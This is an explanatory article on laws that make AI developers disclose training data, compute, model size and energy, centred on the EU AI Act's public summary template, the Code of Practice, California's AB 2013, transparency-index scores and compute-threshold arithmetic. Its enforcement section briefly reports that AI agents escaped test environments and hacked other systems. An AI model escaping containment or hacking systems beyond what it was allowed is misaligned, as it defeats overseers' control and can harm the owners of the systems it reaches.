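# Laws requiring AI developers to disclose training data and compute

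## Why lawmakers asked for disclosure, and what the laws cover

Training-disclosure laws require AI developers, the companies that make AI models and put them on the market, to report what went into those models. The two main examples are the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and a California statute, AB 2013, in force since January 2026. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products; the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all qualify. Both laws require developers to publish an account of their training data. The EU also requires figures on computing power and model size, though developers mostly report these to regulators, not the public.

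Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and developers count training text in billions or trillions of tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so a small model trained on more data can take as much compute as a much larger one. A modality is a kind of data, such as text, image, audio or video.

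### What developers stopped publishing

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, included a table of the model's training datasets. The largest was a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at 410 billion tokens. WebText2, which OpenAI collected by following links across the web, had 19 billion, and a collection named Books1 had 12 billion. OpenAI also reported that Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training examples and WebText2 supplied 22%, although Common Crawl was more than twenty times as large. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) lists the remaining shares as 8% for each of two book collections and 3% for English-language Wikipedia. The Common Crawl text came from 41 monthly snapshots, and filtering cut it from 45 terabytes (compressed) to 570 gigabytes.

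OpenAI also charted training compute. The three-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used about 50 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model around a tenth of its size, used about the same amount.

Even this account was incomplete. OpenAI described Books1 and Books2 only as "internet-based books corpora", so a novelist could not tell from the paper whether they included a particular book.

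In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model on publicly available data, "such as internet data", and on data licensed from other companies. It withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the dataset construction and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

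Competition could justify withholding almost anything on that list, but the safety reason fits some items better than others. Details of architecture and training method might help someone reproduce a dangerous model, while it is harder to see how naming a collection of books would be dangerous. OpenAI also promised to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That promise was voluntary, but EU law now requires a similar arrangement, in which regulators can see information that the public cannot.

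Later documentation followed the pattern set by the GPT-4 report. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces how OpenAI moved from one long research paper to a scattered mix of launch posts, model pages and system cards (documents on capabilities and safety that accompany a release). Other developers made similar changes, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) adds privacy to the reasons they may give for disclosing less.

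The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of university researchers has published since 2023, measures the retreat from disclosure. ("Foundation model" is the research term for roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose AI model.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored the flagship models of 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. Seven developers submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two team members scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the developers could then contest their scores.

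The average score was 40.69 out of 100, and scores on data and compute were lower. In the figures below, from Wan and colleagues, "data acquisition" covers where the data came from, "data properties" covers features like its size and mix of languages, and "compute" covers hardware, operations and environmental impact.

| Developer | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
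| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% |

Only IBM and Writer, two companies that sell mainly to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons why other developers disclose so little. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data (Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion), and developers may see their investment in compute as a competitive advantage. They also argue that these pressures do not fully explain the lack of disclosure, because IBM faced the same environment and earned every available point on data and compute. This argument is only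 partly convincing, because IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company working at that scale has fewer valuable secrets to protect than a frontier developer.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so the 2025 result was a sharp fall. Some of the fall comes from stricter marking. The researchers rewrote the index for 2025, and only 9 of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged. But developers also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, reported a training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Developers also became less willing to take part. Of those contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

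A newer audit, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), avoids the problem of changing criteria by applying the same 24 of the 2025 indicators to every release it covers. It scores 41 releases from 17 families of models whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download, and compares each release with the one before it in the same family. Disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. For the first Llama model, Meta named its data sources and gave the share of each, but its later Llama reports have no equivalent breakdown. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 to 3.

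In this sample, 37 of the 41 releases met the criterion for stating how much data developers used, but only two met the one for final training compute. Some reports gave hours of processor time or a compute budget, but without enough detail to qualify. A language model did the first round of coding, which both authors then checked. The sample leaves out closed models such as OpenAI's flagships. Since downloadable models tend to come with more documentation than closed ones, the audit probably overstates how much the industry discloses.

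### Who wants the information, and for what

Copyright holders have the most immediate use for disclosure. An author or news publisher wants to know whether a developer copied particular works, so that they can sue or negotiate a licence. A description of the dataset gives them only a lead. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched each purpose of disclosure with the least information that would serve it. They concluded that a copyright owner needs "membership access", the ability to submit a work and get a yes or no on whether it is in the training data. They also note that if courts decide that training on copyrighted works is fair use, which US law permits without a licence, disclosure will not protect creators at all.

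People whose personal data ended up in a training set are in a similar position. A general statement that a dataset contains personal information lets customers avoid the product, but a particular person cannot learn from it whether their own name or photograph is included. To find out, they too would need membership access, which Shen and colleagues found no current policy requires.

Downstream developers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, take on whatever legal and quality problems come with it. For example, a firm making a Polish-language legal assistant would like to know how much Polish text the model was trained on. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that downstream developers now have their own channel for complaining to the EU about a model developer's documentation or copyright policy.

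Researchers want the training data to interpret what models do. If the questions in a test also appear in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. None of the 13 developers in the transparency index adequately disclosed this overlap, and none of the 41 releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met the same criterion. Researchers also study how the choice and filtering of data affect what a model memorises and which groups' writing is left out. A summary is not detailed enough for much of this work. Shen and colleagues think that judging whether a dataset represents the population requires the whole dataset or a large random sample of it.

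Safety regulators care more about compute than about training data because compute roughly indicates how capable a model is likely to be. The AI Act uses it to help decide which models are subject to extra safety duties.

The EU's lawmakers singled out copyright holders when explaining why the AI Act requires disclosure of training data. Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, calls for more transparency about training data, including copyrighted material, so that "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" can enforce their rights under EU law. The summary of training data should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main data collections that went into the model, and it must take account of trade secrets.

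Scientific research is a lesser aim of the EU rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats it as one interest among several in the explanatory notice that accompanies its summary form. Lawmakers designed the public disclosures mainly to help people assert legal rights, which helps to explain why they seem so thin to someone hoping to reproduce a model. Copyright holders also get only limited help. Under the next recital, on the Commission's *Recital 108* page, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) checks that a developer has published a summary and has a copyright policy, but does not go through the training data work by work.

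### The laws and their dates

The EU AI Act binds any developer that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53(1)(d) requires developers to publish a summary of the content used for training, on a mandatory template the Commission issued in July 2025. Article 53 also requires technical documentation for regulators, information for downstream developers and a policy for complying with EU copyright law. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

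The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is voluntary. Developers may sign it to show how they comply with the Act. It includes a Model Documentation Form for details such as size, compute and energy, most of which only regulators may request. Developers that don't sign must still meet every obligation in the Act and show compliance another way. Signatories scored slightly higher than non-signatories in the 2025 transparency index, but Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to factors such as usage policies.

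AB 2013 is also binding. It requires developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images, to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, including whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information, but it does not have to cover parameters or training compute. Shen and colleagues point out that the statute sets no standard format and assigns no agency to enforce it. The developer xAI has challenged the law in court.

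| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force, with most duties to follow in stages |
| September 2024 | California's governor signs AB 2013 |
| July 2025 | The Code of Practice and the Commission's template appear |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose AI models begin |
| 1 January 2026 | AB 2013 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the EU duties |
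| 2 August 2027 | EU deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

In the summer of 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not change the August 2025 start date or the August 2027 deadline for general-purpose models.

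Enforcement began on schedule. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The transparency index describes the period before the laws could be enforced, because developers prepared their reports for it in May and June 2025. Some of the remaining gaps exist because EU law does not require public summaries until 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025.

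## What the EU makes developers publish about training data, and what they have published

A developer that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data by release day, both on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form every developer must use. The form has three parts: general information about the model, a list of data sources, and an account of how the developer dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The summary must cover every stage of training, from initial training on web text to later tuning of the model's behaviour. If the developer keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

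Open-source developers must also publish a summary of their training data, although Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts them from preparing technical documentation for regulators and downstream developers. They lose that exemption if their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

### How much developers must disclose about each source

Developers publish the total size of their training data only as a range. For text, the choices are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The boundaries are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. These ranges are too wide to tell most models apart. The blogger Maynard compared 11 summaries and found six in the top range for text and five in the middle one. The top range included Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion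 parameters. Exact token counts are reserved for the AI Office.

The detail required about each source depends on where the data came from:

| Source | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any licensing deals, and for which modalities |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
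| Web scraping | Names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), collection dates, kinds of site, and a list of the top domains |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with the model or data from its other products, which products, and the modalities |
| Synthetic data (the output of other AI models) | Modalities, the names of any models on the market that produced it, and information about any others |
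| Anything else, such as scanned books or work by paid annotators | A description in words |

A public dataset, for this purpose, is one that a third party compiled and that anyone can download free, such as a snapshot of Common Crawl. It counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data the developer used in that modality. For a model trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 150 billion tokens, so the developer could leave out the name of a 100-billion-token collection, enough text for several hundred thousand novels. The rule would have let OpenAI leave Books1 out of a summary for GPT-3, even if Books1 was a public dataset. Books1 had 12 billion tokens, and 3% of GPT-3's Common Crawl text alone is 12.3 billion.

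For scraped data, developers must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. A developer that scraped one million domains would list 100,000. An illustrator whose small portfolio site ranked 400,000th would not find it on the list, even if the developer had used every picture on it. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up that scraped the same million domains would list 1,000.

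The domain list also leaves out sites whose pages the developer got through Common Crawl, because those pages are reported under public datasets. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. This is close to the "membership access" that Shen and colleagues think copyright owners need, but it is voluntary and identifies only websites, not individual works.

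Developers and their critics have also struggled to interpret the 10% rule. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about its scope soon after the template appeared. The template's wording, "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable", could mean a separate list for each modality or one combined list. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) explains that if a model's training data is mostly text, text-heavy sites could fill a combined list and push out the sites that supplied its images and video. A combined ranking also needs a common measure for text and video, and the Commission did not choose one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* does not resolve the ambiguity, because it refers only to the top 10% of all scraped domains.

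The last part of the template covers opt-outs and illegal content. EU copyright law lets developers mine online works for training unless the rights holder has reserved that right, for instance through robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit. Developers must describe how they identify and respect these reservations. They must also describe in general terms how they keep out illegal material such as child sexual abuse images, terrorist content and pirated works.

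The required detail is uneven mostly because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. It reasoned that naming datasets that are already public reveals little, and that rights holders who licensed their work already know about the deal. It decided against requiring the exact mix of sources because how a developer selects and combines data is commercially sensitive. The argument about licences is weaker where an aggregator or collecting society acts for many rights holders, because a writer whose work is part of such a deal may not know which developer bought the licence.

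### What the template kept from the open-science blueprint

Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, had worked with the Mozilla Foundation on a rival version of the form before the Commission published its own. Open Future recognised several of their ideas in the Commission's form. The Commission adopted their account of the interests that disclosure serves, from copyright and privacy to research and fair competition. It also used their categories of data source and covered all stages of training, as they had proposed.

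The Commission's template left out much of the detail in the blueprint, which called for precise dataset sizes, fuller disclosure of licensed data, and technical descriptions of how developers filtered, anonymised and labelled their data. For scraped content, the blueprint proposed a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains in each modality. The template covers a larger share, the top 10%, but it lacks the weights and the clear separation by modality.

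Open Future attributes the changes to industry lobbying, while the Commission says it struck a balance after two rounds of consultation, the first of which drew over 430 responses. Open Future also predicted that asking for "general descriptions" would produce boilerplate, and it was right about some of the summaries that followed.

### What developers have filed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the obligation began. Google followed with Gemini 3 in November and Mistral with its 3-series models in December. None of them came with a completed template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces what the companies published instead, which was one sentence each from OpenAI and Google and three from Mistral. In its sentence, OpenAI mentioned public internet data, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. All three companies had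 signed the Code of Practice.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026; GPAI means general-purpose AI) reports the first systematic search for these summaries and presents a method for grading them. The method breaks the template into 242 checks. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1, weighted by importance, and a second person verifies the scores. The transparency grade is based on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade is based on accessibility and ease of comprehension.

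By 12 January 2026 they had found five documents to assess, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Four were labelled as summaries and came from smaller developers. The best of these, for the Swiss AI Initiative's open model Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The fifth document accompanied Microsoft's Phi-4 and resembled the template but did not claim to be a public summary. It scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness. Its answer to a question about whether Microsoft had used public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

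Most of the large developers filed only as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the position in early August. The Lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, is based at Trinity College Dublin. By early December its running count, on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page, had reached 80 summaries found and 46 judged missing. The Lab had graded 64 of them:

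| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

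Some of the rise from 39 to 80 comes from summaries that are not yet legally required. Twelve of the 16 summaries still awaiting grades are Microsoft's, and some of these cover models from 2023, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, whose summaries are not due until August 2027.

The count of missing summaries is even less certain. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 models, Anthropic for six, and OpenAI and IBM for four each. IBM's inclusion is surprising because it earned every available point for data in the transparency index. Evidently a company can be open about its data and still not file the EU's form, or file it where researchers can't find it. Some of the other models may not need a separate summary, because the Commission lets one document cover several models if its content would be identical. The Lab calls its list preliminary. The list may also be too short, since it includes no models from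 the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot, neither of which appears among the companies that have filed.

### The same question, answered twice

The field for large public datasets shows the difference between a high grade and a low one. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5 of Apertus, was graded B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness. In this field it lists 18 datasets, six each for text, audio and images, with a description and licence for each. One is a speech collection drawn from European Parliament sessions, and another is a set of 25 million medical images. The Institute also voluntarily reports a total of 17 trillion text tokens.

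OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in one sentence, "The training data for GPT-6 Astra includes text from Common Crawl." OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5.5 and doesn't specify which of Common Crawl's many snapshots it used, so website owners cannot check whether their pages were in those snapshots.

OpenAI also ticked the boxes for public image, audio and video datasets but named none, which is hard to reconcile with the 3% rule. If no image dataset exceeded 3% of the total, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, and the same is true of audio and video. Otherwise, its answer is incomplete.

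Other fields in the GPT-6 Astra summary have similar problems. The template requires a list of domains, but OpenAI gave categories such as "legal and government resources". The licensing question offers only yes and no, but OpenAI added a third box marked "Other" and explained that its partnerships may include the right to display content as well as access to archives. It named one crawler, GPTBot, but dated the crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded, so some of that data must have come from a source not identified in the answer. OpenAI also wrote that its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filtering and keyword rules, so it is unclear whether it used them for this model.

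The Apertus summary also has gaps. The Institute ticked "yes" for crawlers but gave no crawler names, dates or domains, and ticked "yes" for synthetic data without naming the models that produced it. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping, but readers could not tell from Anthropic's summaries whether Reddit was among its sources. The Lab also found that xAI's summary for Grok described no measures to remove child sexual abuse material.

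### How far to trust the grades

The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. The Lab's evaluators work from the published document, so they can spot missing or inconsistent answers but cannot check the answers against the training data. A developer could get an A even if it left out a pirated book collection, as long as it wrote everything else clearly.

A developer can also score well because it has little to report. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed data, about which the template requires almost nothing, and got an A for usefulness in the January study. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) assessment gave OpenAI 100% for usefulness on private datasets, although the evaluators noted that OpenAI's description lacked recommended information. Optional fields also count, so a developer that did only what the law requires would lose points, and a C grade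 does not mean that a summary breaks the law.

The graders have ties to the Mozilla Foundation, which helped write the rejected blueprint. Gahntz, one of the three designers of the method, leads the foundation's AI policy work, and the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* confirms that Mozilla paid for the work. These ties might have made the graders stricter about detail that the Commission chose not to require. But the summaries are public and the Lab publishes its notes on each one, so readers can check the criticisms. The contrast between 18 datasets and one does not depend on the scoring method.

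Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a perfect summary would not explain why developers included the data it lists. For example, developers do not reveal the rules their crawlers use to select pages, and those rules can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites.

### Why the large developers disclosed so little

In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements, while Mistral did not reply, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. The ambiguity of the 10% rule partly supports this explanation, but it does not explain why a company would leave out its crawler's name, which the AI Accountability Lab found missing from Mistral's summaries in August.

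*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small open-source teams could publish a summary, well-funded laboratories could too. This is right about the paperwork, but a commercial laboratory has more kinds of data to describe, and the owner of any website it names might sue. The Swiss team used no licensed or user data and already wanted to publish its sources.

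Open Future guessed that developers were waiting for a rival to file first, or that they did not want to admit they all train on much the same material, namely everything publicly available. If their training material is that similar, their domain lists would be nearly identical and would reveal no real trade secrets. That would undermine the case for keeping the lists secret from competitors, but it would not reduce the risk of copyright lawsuits.

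### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office, which can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). Fines can reach 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% figure sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. For the summaries, the AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly.

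Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the first formal requests, sent in late August. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and risk. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions, but she did not name them. Companies must reply, and if one does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer.

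This approach puts pressure first on developers that filed nothing. A company that published a vague summary and answered the Commission's informal questions would not have met either of Virkkunen's criteria. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel, so outsiders can now report such cases.

The most prominent enforcement since then has concerned safety. Euronews published *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said the AI Office was still investigating whether developers' training data summaries comply.

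## Compute, model size and energy, reported mainly to regulators

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers to record in their technical documentation how many parameters a model has and how much compute and energy went into training it. The AI Office can request this documentation, but EU law does not require developers to publish any of the three figures. The public summary gives only a broad range for the size of the training data. Developers may publish more, but the transparency index found that few do.

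### Who gets which figures

Oliver and Bommasani's transparency chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to have this documentation ready when they release a model and to keep old versions for ten years. They can record it on the Code's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities (the regulators in each member state), downstream developers, or some combination of them.

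The AI Office can get the most precise figures. Developers report the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the training compute to at least two significant figures. They also report how many days training took and how many chip-days it used, by type of chip.

National authorities get a range for the number of parameters, the data size to one significant figure, the training compute to its order of magnitude, and one of four ranges for training time. They get figures for energy use and the compute needed to run the finished model at the same precision as the AI Office. Both can also see how the developer measured these figures and why it made its main design choices.

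Downstream developers get a parameter range, a general description of the architecture, and some information about where the data came from and how the model's developer processed it, but no figure for compute or energy. The lowest of the eight possible parameter ranges ends at 500 million and the highest starts at 1 trillion. Annex XII of the Act lists the number of parameters among the things downstream developers should receive, so a range is less than the Act's wording suggests.

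Developers must give downstream companies this information without waiting for a request, and normally have 14 days to answer further questions. Regulators must request it, and national authorities must do so through the AI Office, for instance when checking a high-risk product that one company built on another's model. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items that are "strictly necessary" for the task, so the AI Office cannot collect every developer's full form in case it proves useful.

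Article 78 of the Act requires those who receive the information to protect trade secrets and keep the data secure. The Code encourages signatories to "consider" whether they can publish some or all of the information, but a company that considers publishing and decides against it has still complied.

### The compute thresholds

EU regulators use training compute to help decide which rules apply to a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. The Commission chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size and data size in one number. It acknowledges that compute is an imperfect guide to what a model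 can do.

The 10²³ FLOP threshold is roughly the compute developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The news site PPC Land reports that the Commission's eight reference models had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³, would exceed the threshold. But a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still be general-purpose.

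The Act itself sets a higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. A developer that knows a planned training run will cross the threshold must therefore give notice before the run ends.

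Developers can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Neither threshold appears to have changed by early December 2026, although the Commission must adjust the higher one when technology requires it. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update, and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described an internal document that gave low priority to new rules on the criteria for designating models.

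Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one yet. A list would give the first official indication of how much compute many commercial models used, since most listed models would presumably have used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Estimating compute

Developers can estimate compute from a model's design or from the hardware used to train it, and the Commission's guidelines cover both methods. For the design-based estimate, developers count about two operations per parameter to run each token through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Total compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

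The Model Documentation Form includes sample entries of 7.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. A model with those figures would need:

6 × (7.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about two-thirds of the systemic-risk threshold.

The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chip-days by the work each chip does in a day. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the same training run would take about 190,000 chip-days, or 60 days on 3,200 chips. If the developer reported these figures, the EU's rules would divide them up as follows:

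| | Public | Downstream developer | National authority | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Nothing | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Training text, in tokens | Over 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion, from the public summary | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Training compute, in FLOP | Nothing | Nothing | 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Training time | Nothing | Nothing | 1–3 months | 60 days; 190,000 H100 days |

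From the two ranges, a downstream developer could work out that training took at least 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but not whether the model had crossed the systemic-risk threshold, because the data range has no upper limit. The national authority might also be unsure. If the model's developer rounded 6.6 × 10²⁴ to the nearest power of ten instead of rounding down, it would report 10²⁵, which is the threshold.

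The AI Office could also compare the design-based and hardware-based estimates to catch mistakes. The form's sample answers would fail this check because they only show developers how to format their answers and do not all describe the same model. The sample training compute is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times what the sample parameters and tokens imply.

### Where the estimates fail

The formula overstates training compute for mixture-of-experts models if it is applied to their total parameters, because these models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active parameter count is the correct one to use, and it gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Using the total count gives 6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.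 But the Model Documentation Form has a field only for total parameters, so regulators would need to find the active count in the description of the architecture or ask for it.

Reinforcement learning can cause the opposite problem, making the formula's figure too low. In this stage of training, a model typically writes many attempts at a task and learns from how they score. Producing these attempts takes compute, but the developer's count of training tokens may not include them.

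It also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which Recital 111 of the Act includes in the total. Suppose a third of the tokens in the worked example came from a 500-billion-parameter model that the developer ran itself. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so those 5 trillion tokens would add 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total would rise to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer would have to notify the Commission.

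Hardware records can capture this extra work, but the compute estimate depends on how efficiently the chips ran. The same 190,000 chip-days would imply about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% of peak speed and 8.2 × 10²⁴ at 50%. For a model near the threshold, the efficiency a developer assumes could determine whether the developer has to notify.

### Companies that modify a model

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its documentation then needs to cover only the changes and the new training data. In the worked example, the limit would be 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the company has no right to the original compute figure. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the company cannot find or estimate that figure, it must use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the limit for a systemic-risk model and a third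 of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

The fallback for an ordinary model is therefore about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, 66 times lower than the true limit in this example. Few companies fine-tune models on that scale, but those that do could face legal duties simply because the original developer kept its compute confidential.

### Energy

Developers report the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, to two significant figures. If they don't know it, they can estimate it from compute, or write "N/A" when a cloud or hardware company has not given them the information they need. For the finished model, they report the compute needed for a test task of their choice, such as generating 100,000 tokens, because the energy used in operation depends on more than the model itself.

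The Commission has not set a standard method for measuring energy, and the document Bertuzzi described gave that work low priority for 2026 too. Developers choose their own method and describe it in about 100 words. In the worked example, 190,000 chip-days at 700 watts per chip would come to about 3,200 megawatt-hours. Another developer might include the rest of the server and the cooling system and report a much higher figure for the same training run. Regulators will struggle to compare models until there is a common method, and the public gets no figures.

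### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. That complaint is weak on compute and energy, whatever its merits on other parts of the Code, because Annex XI of the Act requires those figures from developers whether or not they sign.

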